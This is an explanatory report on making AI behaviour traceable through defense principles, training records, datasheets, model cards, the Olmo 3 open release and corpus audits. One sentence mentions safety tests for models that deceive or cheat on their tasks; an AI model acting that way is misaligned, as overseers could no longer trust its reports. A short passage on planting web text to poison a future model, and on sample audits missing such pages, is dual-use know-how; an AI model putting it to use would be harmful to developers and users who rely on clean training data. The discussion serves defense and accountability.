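# Training-data provenance, documentation and attribution as means of tracing AI behavior

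## What do defense principles ask of a traceable AI system?

An AI system is traceable if the right people can follow its behavior back to its data, methods and design decisions. Engineers and officials pursue traceability in two ways. They keep records of where the training data came from, how the builders processed it, which settings they chose and who approved the result. They also use training-data attribution, a family of statistical methods that estimate how much each piece of training data contributed to a given model output. Both approaches are hardest to apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which learn from trillions of words of text.

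In February 2020 the US Department of Defense made "traceable" one of five ethical principles for its AI. *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* reports that Dana Deasy, then the Department's chief information officer, said the principles cover both combat and noncombat uses. The traceability principle commits the Department to develop and deploy AI so that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding of technology, development processes, and operational methods", including "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". The Department of Defense (2021) reaffirmed this text a year later for AI "of any scale".

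### From "technical experts" to "relevant personnel"

The wording comes from the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* of October 2019. The Board, an independent committee that advises the Department, had spent 15 months on public hearings and expert meetings. In its version, the Department's AI engineering discipline had to be "sufficiently advanced such that technical experts possess an appropriate understanding" of the same three things: the technology, the development processes and the operational methods.

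Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, attributed most of the differences between the two versions to lawyers (Navy Times, *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*, 2020). But he said the Department had gone further than its advisers with this change, because "relevant personnel" includes more people than "technical experts". That seems at least partly right. An operator who has to decide whether to trust a flagged target also needs some understanding of the technology, and the Defense Innovation Board wrote in the supporting document to its *AI Principles* that commanders, operators and legal advisers must understand the technologies under their authority.

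The edit also removed a minimum standard. Under the Board's sentence, if the Department's best engineers can't understand how a system works, the engineering field isn't advanced enough and the Department falls short. The adopted sentence requires only that relevant people have an appropriate understanding, and the 2021 memorandum defines neither "relevant" nor "appropriate". US diplomats had defended "appropriate" in 2016, in talks on autonomous weapons, on the ground that no single standard could set the right level of human judgment for every weapon. That argument is reasonable for autonomous weapons, but when the word is applied to traceability, a buyer can't tell from the principle alone whether a set of documents satisfies it.

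One of the six principles in NATO's 2021 AI strategy is "Explainability and Traceability". Under it, NATO and its members promise AI applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent, including through the use of review methodologies, sources, and procedures", with verification and validation at NATO or national level. The principle doesn't specify who must be able to understand the applications. Unlike the American version, it doesn't mention development processes or documentation, though "sources" may mean data sources. It adds the word "explainability", which usually means that a person can get a reason for a particular output. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) interprets even "traceability" alone as requiring the user to understand both the result and how the system arrived at it, but concedes that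 this is very hard in a system with many layers.

### What the Board had in mind

The Board's supporting document is a better guide to what "traceable" meant in practice than either of the official sentences. It divides the work of traceability between development and deployment.

During development, the developers should give the responsible official in the Department the design methodology, the design documents and the data sources. The Board wanted the data documentation to cover each dataset's purpose, contents and collection method as well as its origins. It pointed to datasheets (structured descriptions of a dataset) and model cards (the equivalent for a trained model) as an emerging best practice. It also noted that the Department makes some datasets and uses others, so it may either supply this documentation or receive it. In its discussion of testing, the Board asked developers to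 write down their assumptions about the operating environment, the sensors, the data and the algorithm, because assumptions that are harmless individually may interact.

The suggestions for deployment are more tentative. Testers could automatically run hypothetical cases through a fielded system to look for bias, brittleness or distributional shift, which is a difference between the conditions in which the system was trained and those in which it now works. Units could hold after-action reviews, which require the system to store enough data about what it did. The Board worried about storage on small front-line devices with tight limits on weight and power, and called for research on the trade-off. Program managers could log who had access to a system, under what authority and, for some systems, for what purpose. The purpose matters because of what the Board called off-label use, in which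 someone applies a system built for one task to another.

Logs create a security risk in defense settings. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) also extends traceability from development through operation to users' behavior and audits, but it warns that an adversary who reaches the audit interface could work out how the algorithm behaves and attack it.

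When the Board proposed probing systems with hypothetical cases, it acknowledged "the inability to trace all of the data" for systems that keep learning from new data after deployment, a practice known as online learning. It thought the accumulated probe results could serve as a sufficient history of such a system's operation. Whether they are sufficient depends on what the history is for. Suppose a weekly probe shows that a system that recognized a certain truck in March fails to do so in April. The commander now knows when the change occurred and has a good reason to stop relying on the system for trucks, but doesn't know which of April's data caused the change.

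The Board discussed explainable AI, meaning systems that can give the logic behind a recommendation, under a separate principle, "Reliable". It said the level of explanation should depend on the mission, with perhaps none needed where no life, well-being or property is at stake and much more where lives are. Its recommendations treat the "black box" problem, people's inability to understand how a system reached a conclusion, as a subject for research. The Board's "traceable" therefore mostly requires records, logs and tests, and a contractor could meet all of those requirements and still be unable to explain why the system acted as it did in a particular case. NATO, by contrast, commits to both records and explanations under one joint heading.

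### How developers build a frontier model

When the Pentagon adopted its principles, an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2020) gave systems that scan aerial imagery for targets as an example of what they covered. NATO's revised strategy, which came later, keeps its six principles but distinguishes narrow AI, which does specific tasks, from frontier and foundation models, which serve many purposes. It also flags the governance problems that arise when armed forces use civilian products. A frontier model has a longer history than an image classifier, and more people have worked on it. The stages below follow the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of general-purpose AI and its risks; the design decisions are illustrations.

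Developers start by gathering text, images and other material from across the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out what they judge harmful or useless. The text that remains makes up the pretraining corpus. Developers measure its size in tokens, the units of text a language model reads, which average about three quarters of an English word. Suppose engineers tune a quality filter on English pages and it discards most of the Pashto. Years later, the model could misread a Pashto field report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that current systems underperform in languages that are less common in their training data.

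In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token. Whenever it predicts badly, the training algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Before the run, the team has to choose the mixture, which is how much of the training each source gets. If the team repeats an army's well-written equipment manuals many times, the model may later recite a specification that the army abandoned ten years ago.

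Pretraining produces a base model, which post-training shapes for use. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalizes others. The reward may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check. One small decision at this stage is what to tell the people who compare answers. If their instructions favor a definite answer over "I can't tell", the model may learn to name a vehicle even when nobody could identify it from the picture.

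An AI system includes more than a model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system in which OpenAI combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, content filters and web access. Another component is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or customer places before the user's input. Those instructions might require the model to always choose one category from a fixed list that omits farm machinery.

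At deployment, the customer decides who uses the system, for what, and with which inputs. For example, the customer might heavily compress images to send them over a slow radio link, even though the system was tested on sharp ones. Developers also keep changing the product after release, often through further training or by connecting it to databases of recent facts, so an investigator must determine which version was running at the time of the incident.

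Different organizations sometimes carry out different stages, which may cause a defense investigator more difficulty than any single stage. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steered a customer to an unsuitable mortgage. To review the case, the bank needs to know which fine-tuned version was live, which prompt templates were active and who approved them. According to the paper, this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads in many current deployments. The bank is investigating its own product, but a ministry would have to collect the same facts from a model developer, an integrator and its own program office. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) found that the Pentagon's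 procedures for buying software cover model traceability weakly or not at all.

### Three questions about one fault

Suppose that all these records exist and that the investigators have them. They can then ask:

- Who decided what? The answer consists of names, dates, approvals and reasons. The Board wanted it because AI systems are tools with no legal or moral agency, so responsibility has to rest with people: those with authority over design, purchase and testing, and in wartime also the commanders and operators.
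- What data went in? This is a question about provenance, the documented origin and handling of a dataset or model from source to use.
- What caused this behavior? The answer is a claim about what would have happened otherwise.

The causal question needs the most care. Take one photograph, and let f(D) be the score that a model gives to the label "launcher" for that photograph after training on a dataset D. Let S be some part of D, perhaps a single image, perhaps everything from one supplier. The counterfactual effect of S is then

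f(D) − f(D without S),

the difference between the score the model gives and the score it would give if the developer trained it again from the start and left S out. A large positive number means that S pushed the model toward "launcher". Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data give slightly different models, and a careful experimenter averages over several runs on each side of the minus sign.

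Retraining a model without the data in question takes an afternoon for a small image classifier, but it isn't feasible as a routine check for a frontier model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Attribution methods are designed to estimate the effect of removing the data without retraining the model. Causes outside the training data can be much easier to test. To find out whether a line in the system prompt mattered, one can delete it and run the model again.

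Definitions of "traceable" disagree on whether it includes what caused a system's behavior. The international standard for software life cycles, as *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes it, requires only that one can establish relationships between items such as a requirement and a test. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) requires much more. One must establish how a system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. Ojewale and colleagues fall somewhere between, defining traceability as the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions "produced" a behavior. "Produced" can mean everything that was in place when the behavior occurred, which a good log records, or only the part that made a difference. The US principle can also be read either way, since it refers to understanding development processes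 and data sources but never mentions a particular output.

A hypothetical case shows why the ambiguity matters. A reconnaissance system flags a grain truck parked on a concrete yard as a mobile missile launcher. An analyst catches the mistake, and investigators open the system's file, which is complete. It gives the names of the engineer who approved the list of labels, the contractor who supplied 6,000 photographs of launchers, and the officer who set the alert threshold. It also gives the source and date of every image. The investigators find that somebody mislabeled fuel trucks as launchers in one batch of 200 pictures.

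The investigators now know who decided what and what data went in. To test whether the bad batch caused the error, they retrain the classifier without it, and the new model makes the same mistake. Sending the original photograph without compression doesn't change the label either. When they paint grass over the concrete in the photograph, the label changes to "truck". The network had learned to treat concrete as evidence of a launcher because the 6,000 launcher photographs, all correctly labeled, came almost entirely from parades and depots, while the trucks in the training set stood in fields and on dirt roads.

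Nothing in the file was false, and a careful reader might have suspected the concrete from the start, but that reader had better reason to suspect the mislabeled batch. The documents gave the investigators a list of candidates, and they needed retraining and an edited photograph to narrow it down. They learned only then that the contractor's choice of where to photograph launchers, which had looked like a logistical detail, was the one among many recorded decisions that deserved serious discussion.

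Something similar has happened with radar. MSTAR is a collection of radar images of vehicles that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the defense research agency DARPA released in the late 1990s. Neural networks have scored near 99 percent on its standard test for several years. But the backgrounds differ between classes of vehicle because of how the images were collected, as *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) explains. A network can therefore do better than chance without seeing a vehicle. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, including one in which a network trained only on backgrounds scored above 40 percent. In another, a trained network's score fell from 98 percent to 33 percent when researchers removed the background, almost as low as the 27 percent it scored when they masked only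 the vehicle.

Most of those studies used small networks and single training runs, so the exact figures deserve some caution. They also concern classifiers with one narrow job, which are simple to test by masking part of an image. Masking locates the cause in the image but doesn't identify the training examples that made the network depend on the background. Those examples are much harder to find when the training data runs to trillions of tokens.

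## What do datasheets, model cards and training records tell a reader?

The investigators in the launcher example had a complete file, but an outsider studying a real system usually has to start with a datasheet and a model card. The training record, a log the developer keeps for its own use, contains the most detailed account of how the model was made.

### What each field can answer

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrows the datasheet from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. It groups its questions about a dataset under seven headings. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes a companion document for trained models, one or two pages long, with nine sections. The right-hand column of the table shows how far each field helps a reader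 find out who decided what, what data went in and what caused a given behavior.

| Field | What the writer fills in | What an investigator can get from it |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet: motivation | Purpose, creators, funders | Who decided to make the dataset |
| Datasheet: composition | Number and type of items, sampling, labels, known errors | What data went in |
| Datasheet: collection | Method, dates, collectors and their pay, consent | What data went in and who gathered it |
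| Datasheet: preprocessing | Cleaning, removal and labeling steps; whether the raw data survives | What data went in and what the makers took out |
| Datasheet: uses | Earlier uses, unsuitable tasks, features that could do harm later | Candidate causes |
| Datasheet: distribution | Recipients, licenses, export controls | Who could have trained on the data |
| Datasheet: maintenance | Maintainer, corrections, updates, old versions | Which version of the data went in |
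| Model card: model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, training method | Who built the model, and which version it is |
| Model card: intended use | Planned uses and users, uses to avoid | Whether the developer or the user chose the task |
| Model card: factors | Groups, instruments and environments that may affect performance | Candidate causes |
| Model card: metrics | Performance measures, decision thresholds, reasons for both | What the developer decided, and why |
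| Model card: evaluation data | Test sets, reasons for choosing them, preprocessing | What the developer tested on |
| Model card: training data | The same details as for the test sets, where possible | What data went in, if the developer discloses it |
| Model card: quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Where errors concentrate, hence candidate causes |
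| Model card: ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, precautions, outside review | What the developer decided about known risks |
| Model card: caveats | Untested groups, further tests needed | Gaps in the testing |

As in the launcher case, the documents offer at most possible causes. One of the two example cards by Mitchell and colleagues covers a classifier that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. When the classifier labels an older man as smiling, it is wrong much more often than for other groups. The paper suggests further training on, for example, images of older men. That would make sense if the original photographs included too few of them. But the people who labeled the photographs may also have judged older faces less consistently, in which case more pictures labeled the same way wouldn't help much. To identify the cause, one would have to correct each fault separately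 and retrain.

Datasheets describe the training data better, but only at the level of the whole dataset. Gebru and colleagues write that datasheets aren't "intended for data provenance or version tracking", nor as proof of what a dataset contains. They wanted creators to think about their choices and users to pick suitable data, so they opposed filling in the form automatically. A careful datasheet might disclose that a fifth of the photographs came from one contractor, but an investigator would need a record for each item to learn whether a particular photograph did.

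A datasheet's answers about people can be too general to show who made a particular decision. *DataComp* (2023), a project on what makes a good collection of captioned images, includes a datasheet that lists 14 organizations, from Apple to Tel Aviv University, as the dataset's creators. A reader can't tell from this who chose a given filter. The reasons for decisions are also easy to lose, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording them in the datasheet. For example, if somebody filled the gaps in a table with the most common value, the datasheet should explain why they did that instead of deleting the rows. Otherwise the next user has to work out the reason from the lineage graph, a map of which data came from which.

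The training-data field is the weak part of a model card. In their template, Mitchell and colleagues warn that this information may "not be possible to provide in practice", and ask for at least some details of how the data is distributed across groups. One of the first two model cards, their example for a classifier that detects toxic comments, withheld its training data as proprietary. It did disclose that the data included comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the New York Times, with labels from crowd workers. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

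### What the developer's own record adds

Suppose a datasheet lists a source with 2 billion tokens of court records. A reader still doesn't know how large a part the source played in training, because that depends on the mixture. If a source contains n tokens and makes up a share w of a training run of T tokens, then training goes over it

wT / n

times on average. With T = 6 trillion and w = 0.2 percent, training covers the court records six times. With w = 0.01 percent, it covers less than a third of them. The mixture weights are in the training record, and without them the list of sources can mislead.

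The record should also identify the version of every filter the developer ran on the data. Engineers usually do this by pointing to a commit, a saved change to the code with an author, a date and a short message. If a model can't answer questions about a certain law, an investigator can then run the recorded filter on the text of that law and see which rule discards it. A datasheet that mentions only "removal of low-quality pages" doesn't identify which filter to run.

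Reinforcement learning needs its own entries, because its dataset may consist mostly of prompts, while the model generates the answers during training. If the program that scores the answers gives slightly higher marks to long ones, nobody could discover this from the prompts. The record has to include the scoring program, its version and preferably a sample of answers with their scores.

Checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training, help show when a behavior emerged. If a model starts refusing questions about ammunition between two checkpoints, an investigator can concentrate on the data and settings from that stretch of training. That stretch may still include millions of documents.

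The reason for a decision is probably the entry developers are most tempted to skip. A log may show that an engineer relaxed a filter. A reviewer will judge that change differently depending on whether the engineer wanted more Arabic text or the team was short of tokens, but can't tell which from the code.

### Olmo 3, the fullest public record

Most developers who give away a model publish only its weights (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*). The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, released much more in November 2025 with Olmo 3, a family of language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) calls the released material the "model flow", defined as every stage, checkpoint, data point and dependency that went into the models.

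Ai2 trained the base models in three stages. The first, pretraining, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text. The second used 100 billion tokens that concentrated on mathematics, code and question answering. The third used long documents, with 50 billion tokens for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger one. For each stage, Ai2 released both the mix, which is the text it trained on, and the larger pool from which it drew the mix. The pretraining pool holds about 9 trillion tokens, so a reader can also examine cleaned text that Ai2 didn't use.

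Ai2 also published the post-training data, which consists of example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and prompts for reinforcement learning. The release includes programs for filtering the data, removing duplicates, training and testing, as well as training logs and intermediate checkpoints. The European Open Source AI Index, which tracks how much developers release, lists both the base model's data and the fine-tuning data as published.

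Some of the most useful details look minor. Ai2 planned the 32B run as one pass through 5.93 trillion tokens but stopped it at 5.5 trillion, so text that appeared only in the unused remainder can't have affected that model in pretraining. The 7B run completed its pass. In the second stage, Ai2 trained two copies of the 32B model in parallel and then merged their weights, so no single sequence of training steps leads to the finished model. Ettinger and colleagues also report that the peak learning rate, which controls how strongly each batch of text changes the weights, is twice as high for the larger model as for the smaller one. They call this unintuitive and add that the larger batches partly make up for it. Without that remark, a later investigator could easily have taken the number for a mistake.

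Suppose the 32B "Think" model, which writes out intermediate steps before its answer, regularly confuses two drugs with similar names. An investigator can test the base model and the checkpoints from each stage of post-training on the same questions. If the confusion first appears after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, those examples are the most likely cause. The investigator can search them for both names, delete any doubtful examples and repeat the fine-tuning.

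Repeating one of Ettinger and colleagues' fine-tuning runs would take 256 graphics processors 36 hours and cost about $18,000 at their assumed price of $2 per processor-hour. The investigator would also have to repeat the later stages, because the released model includes their effects. If the base model already confuses the drugs, the cause could lie anywhere in the trillions of tokens it was trained on. Repeating the whole process would take about eight weeks on 1,024 processors and cost about $2.75 million, and because training is partly random, a single repetition might not be conclusive. An open record therefore lets anyone with the money run causal tests, which are fairly cheap for faults that enter late in training.

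Other researchers already use the stages separately. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) uses four checkpoints of the 7B "Instruct" model, from the base model to the final version. It identifies each by a hash, a short code that changes if the file changes, so others can check that they are testing the same model.

Open training data can also prevent wrong conclusions about what caused a model's behavior. Researchers often test reinforcement learning methods on models whose earlier training data is secret. If that data included the test questions, reinforcement learning may appear to teach a skill when it only brings out memorized answers. Ettinger and colleagues cite work in which spurious rewards did as well as correct ones, and give this contamination as a possible explanation. For Olmo 3, they could compare the reinforcement learning data with the earlier training text and remove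 the overlap.

Ai2 is less careful about causes in its publicity. The release works with OlmoTrace, a tool that links parts of an answer to training text. Ai2's announcement, *Olmo 3*, first says that users can inspect where the model "may have learned" part of a response, then promises that they can see "not only what the model is doing, but why". Only the first claim seems justified, because a matching passage is just a candidate cause.

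The Olmo 3 record also stops at the models that helped make its data. Some of its fine-tuning examples contain synthetic reasoning, which is text generated by another model. Chae and colleagues describe a "hidden heritage problem" in open-weight models generally, in which a model can inherit traits, such as its style of refusing requests, from a system that generated its training examples or rated its answers, and developers rarely disclose such influences in a standard way. An investigator who traces a phrase to a synthetic example must then examine the model that produced it, and cannot trace the phrase further if that model's developer published nothing.

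### What developers document in practice

Nearly every popular model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, now has a card. Chae and colleagues found cards for 498 of the 500 open-weight models with the most downloads there as of January 11, 2026. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) reports cards for 993 of the site's top 1,000 models.

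Many model cards contain little detail. Of the 926 English cards that Toma and colleagues collected, only 231 had at least 1,000 words of description, not counting code. A short card may be adequate for a small variant of a well-documented model, but a few hundred words seem unlikely to cover the nine sections in enough detail to help an investigator. Chae and colleagues counted 376 cards with safety information, or 75 percent, but they searched for keywords, so a vague warning that a model "may generate harmful content" could count. Downloads explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how many such keywords a card contained. Users apparently don't favor models with good documentation, or at least not enough to show in this data.

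These findings fit an older survey of about 32,000 Hugging Face model cards, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024). According to *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), that survey found that the cards varied widely in quality and that sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete.

Even when the information exists, it may be hard to collect. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined 100 Hugging Face cards and the documents for five frontier models, and counted 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names and information about training under 38. A person reading one card can cope with this, but a program comparing hundreds will miss information. The information is also spread across several sources. To build complete cards for a benchmark, Zhang and colleagues had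 to combine each of 2,541 research papers or manuscripts with its code repository and Hugging Face page. In their example, the model's design comes from the paper, its settings from the repository and its license from the Hugging Face page.

The five frontier models were Google's Gemini 3, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5, and the documents date from 2025. Mamirov and colleagues credit Google with detailed sections on training data. OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards, which are longer than model cards and also cover safeguards and testing. In these, Mamirov and colleagues mostly single out the safety tests, which cover attacks by outside experts, biological and cyber risks, deception, and attempts by a model to cheat on its tasks. A buyer can learn a great deal from such tests about what a model does, but little about where the behavior came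 from.

The same paper scores 50 models on a 100-point scale and puts xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic at about 80 percent. A high score is weak evidence of traceability, because training data and its processing count for only 15 points, while safety tests and severe risks count for 45. A developer could publish nothing about its data and still score 85. Three language models produce the scores by voting on whether each topic is detailed, mentioned or absent in the material a search engine returns. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of topics, giving 23 in the text and 36 in a table. The scores are probably good enough to show which topics developers neglect, but differences of a few points between companies don't mean much.

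Mamirov and colleagues chose to use only public material. The May 2024 edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which they describe, scored companies on information the companies supplied. That method can cover more of the record, but it depends on the companies' cooperation.

*From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (Peng, Heyn and Horkoff, 2025) examines some of the better documentation, ten model cards and ten datasheets that cite the original proposals and together contain more than 1,200 sentences. It finds plenty that a software engineer could turn into requirements, along with repetition and uneven detail. But it excludes sentences that only describe how a dataset was made, unless they have direct implications for its use. Those are often the sentences an investigator needs most, so a document can serve engineers well and still be poor for tracing.

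Automation may fix the layout of model cards. Toma and colleagues had a language model write cards for 48 models from their papers and repository files, and just over half of the cards contained no errors. The research paper was the most important input, and the cards were weaker on caveats and recommendations than on facts. A language model can gather information that developers recorded in different places, but it can't recover their reasons for a decision if nobody wrote them down.

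### Why developers withhold data details, and some replies

Good documentation takes staff time, and it can help competitors. Mamirov and colleagues note that a company may lose an advantage by disclosing its training methods, data sources and design choices. Mitchell and colleagues allowed for this from the start, writing that the details section of a model card is no "requirement to compromise private information or reveal proprietary training techniques". The argument for withholding details is strong for exact mixture weights, which a company may have found through many expensive experiments. It is weaker for broad categories of sources, many of which competitors could guess, and weaker still for a source that the company dropped years ago.

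Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet may also expose an organization to legal risk. When they tested their questions with product teams at two large American technology companies, the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions if they were grouped together, so Gebru and colleagues spread them across the form. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also replaced direct questions about compliance with factual ones. Copyright makes the legal risk greater for language models. Chae and colleagues note that people with rights over training data may still assert claims after a developer has released a model under a permissive license. A published list of books or websites would help those people find out whether they have a claim.

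This is a better explanation for developers' silence about their training data than a justification for it. Gebru and colleagues say that people whose data is in a dataset might benefit from a datasheet, and they include a novelist who wants to know whether a company trained on her books. A developer with licenses for its data also has less to fear from listing it. Ai2 reports that it didn't collect data from sites that explicitly disallow it, including paywalled content, which may have made it easier for Ai2 to be open about its data.

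A defense buyer will take the security argument against disclosure most seriously. Someone who knows which websites a developer copies and what its filters let through could plant text on those sites to influence the next model. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* raised a similar concern about adversaries who gain access to an audit interface. But defenders need to know about the same weak points. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) argues that datasheets already include some of the relevant information and would need only a few more questions to document a dataset's security well. Developers could record the answers without publishing all of them.

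Olmo 3 shows that a capable model can have an open record, but its example applies less well to frontier models. Ai2 is a nonprofit that set out to make its models open, and a member of the team concedes in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that "These aren't huge models". A frontier developer has more to lose by publishing its logs, which would be more useful to its rivals.

Much of this conflict is about publication, but a record can be useful without being public. Gebru and colleagues intended their questions for datasets kept inside an organization as well as those it shares. A developer could show its full record to a reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement. The reviewer could then answer a ministry's specific questions, such as whether a disputed source was in the training data and how many times the model trained on it. Competitors and attackers would learn little from the answers. The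 legal risk would shrink less, since a court might order the developer to hand over whatever it had shown the reviewer. The ministry would also have to rely on the reviewer's judgment, and the reviewer would have to rely on the developer to provide the whole record.

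## Can a training corpus of trillions of words be documented and searched?

A reviewer who obtained a developer's whole record still couldn't read the training data. OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a forerunner of Olmo 3, is a convenient example because Ai2 published everything it trained on. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, count 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that makes about 3.45 trillion words, and reading them at 250 words a minute would take

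3.45 trillion / 250 = 13.8 billion minutes,

or about 26,000 years, day and night. A staff that read for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 115,000 person-years.

More than 99 percent of that text is pretraining data. The post-training data has only 1.6 billion tokens, which 40 people could read in one working year. A frontier developer could afford to have people read a set of that size, and it would probably be worth the money, since faults that enter late are also the cheapest to test. For the pretraining corpus, developers have to make do with source lists, automatic labels, counts and samples.

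### Describing text that nobody has read

A source list shows where the text came from and how much came from each source. Ojewale and colleagues want an audit trail to go further and record, at a minimum, each part's source, collection method, license, filtering and deduplication policies, and the version that entered training. They would also log any waiver that let in a doubtful source.

Few developers publish that much. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documents for 41 releases from 17 model families. Thirty-seven gave the size of the corpus, but only three adequately described its mix of subject domains, and only two its mix of languages. Secrecy can't be the whole reason, because 14 of the releases came with substantial access to the training data and code, or enough information to reproduce the work, and none of them met the standard for languages. The standard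 was strict, since a partial answer scored zero.

Documentation can also get worse from one release to the next. Meta's report on the first Llama model listed its data sources and each source's share of training. Islam and Zaman found no equivalent list in the reports on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, although the Llama 3.1 report describes how the data was processed in more detail than the Llama 2 report does.

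Readers may learn little about a corpus's text even from the name of its source. Three widely used corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, draw on Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected hundreds of billions of web pages since 2008. A datasheet for any of them could truthfully list Common Crawl as a source, but their contents differ because their makers used different crawl dates and filters. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) reports that C4 includes text from 15.9 million web domains, RefinedWeb from 33.2 million and Dolma from 45.2 million, but only 10.1 million domains appear in all three.

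The documentation of *IndustryLLM* (2026), a model for industrial purchasing, divides about 100 billion tokens into four parts. The largest, at 60 billion, is labeled only "general corpus". For each part, the documentation lists the kinds of information needed to assess provenance, such as the names and versions of the datasets in the general corpus, so an investigator at least knows what to ask for.

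Developers describe a corpus by running automatic classifiers that label each document by language, topic or quality. Even a small error rate can make the counts for rare categories badly wrong. Suppose 100 documents in a million are in Pashto, and the classifier wrongly labels one in 1,000 of the others as Pashto. The classifier is right 99.9 percent of the time, but it adds about 1,000 false Pashto labels, so about nine in ten of the documents it labels as Pashto are something else. Islam and Zaman cite a 2022 audit by Kreutzer and colleagues that found mislabeled languages in multilingual web corpora, and a 2021 audit of C4 by Dodge and colleagues that found its filters had disproportionately removed text associated with minority identities. A reader of the finished corpus can't detect such a loss unless the developer also kept the rejected pages.

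Deduplication counts show how many copies the developer removed, which matters because models memorize repeated text more easily. The counts depend on what the developer treats as a copy. A program that looks for identical pages will keep both versions of a news agency report that ran under two headlines. Deduplication can also hide the origin of a text, because the surviving copy may come from a website that copied it from elsewhere. Some copies always remain, and Liu and colleagues mention that many documents appear more than ten times in the OLMo pretraining data.

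People can still read a sample, which works well for finding common features of a corpus but badly for rare ones. If auditors read n random documents and find none with a certain fault, they can be 95 percent confident that the fault affects less than about 3/n of the corpus. With n = 10,000, that limit is 0.03 percent, or nearly a million documents in a corpus of 3.2 billion. An audit of this size would therefore almost certainly miss a few hundred pages that an attacker had planted.

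Longpre and colleagues used a better design for a corpus in which a few large sources matter most. They examined nearly 4,000 of the largest domains in the three corpora, plus 10,000 chosen at random from the domains that appear in all three. They warn that domains found in all three may be better known or of higher quality than the rest. Trained annotators labeled all of the large domains by hand but only 2,000 of the random ones.

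### Where the origin of a text gets lost

*Consent in Crisis* is one of three audits that the Data Provenance Initiative, a collective of volunteer researchers, published in 2023 and 2024. The audits remain the most detailed account of how records of training data's origins get lost. Their percentages are now out of date because they describe the datasets and websites of that period.

Some of the loss occurs during crawling. A crawler saves a page and its address, and the developer then strips out menus, advertisements and other clutter to leave the main text. This can easily remove the byline and copyright notice too. If the developer keeps the address, an investigator can look up the page, though it may have changed or disappeared.

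Permission to use the text is harder to reconstruct. Many websites have a robots.txt file, which lists what crawlers may copy. Longpre and colleagues tracked crawlers belonging to AI developers and web archives. In mid-2023, about 1 percent of the tokens in the three corpora came from domains whose file completely barred at least one of these crawlers. By April 2024, this share had risen to 5 to 7 percent overall, and to 20 to 33 percent among the largest domains. Terms of service, which crawlers usually ignore, restricted 45 percent of C4 and often conflicted with the robots.txt file. Restrictions also varied by company. Among C4's largest domains, websites barred OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9 percent of the tokens and Meta's from 4.1 percent.

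These figures show that "permission: yes" is a useless entry in a provenance record. A reviewer would need the crawl date, the crawler's name, and copies of the robots.txt file and the terms as they stood that day. The figures don't show that anyone broke the rules when collecting C4, which comes from an April 2019 crawl, before most of the restrictions existed.

Datasets also lose documentation when they are repackaged. Researchers combine small datasets into collections, others combine those collections, and each uploads the result with a new description. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced 1,858 fine-tuning datasets in 44 popular collections back to their creators. GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, the three websites where people looked up these datasets, gave no license for 69 to 72 percent of them. Volunteer auditors searched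 manually and reduced that share to 30 percent. Much of the missing information therefore existed but had not been passed on with the data. The volunteers also went through about 500 academic papers to find the original sources of the text.

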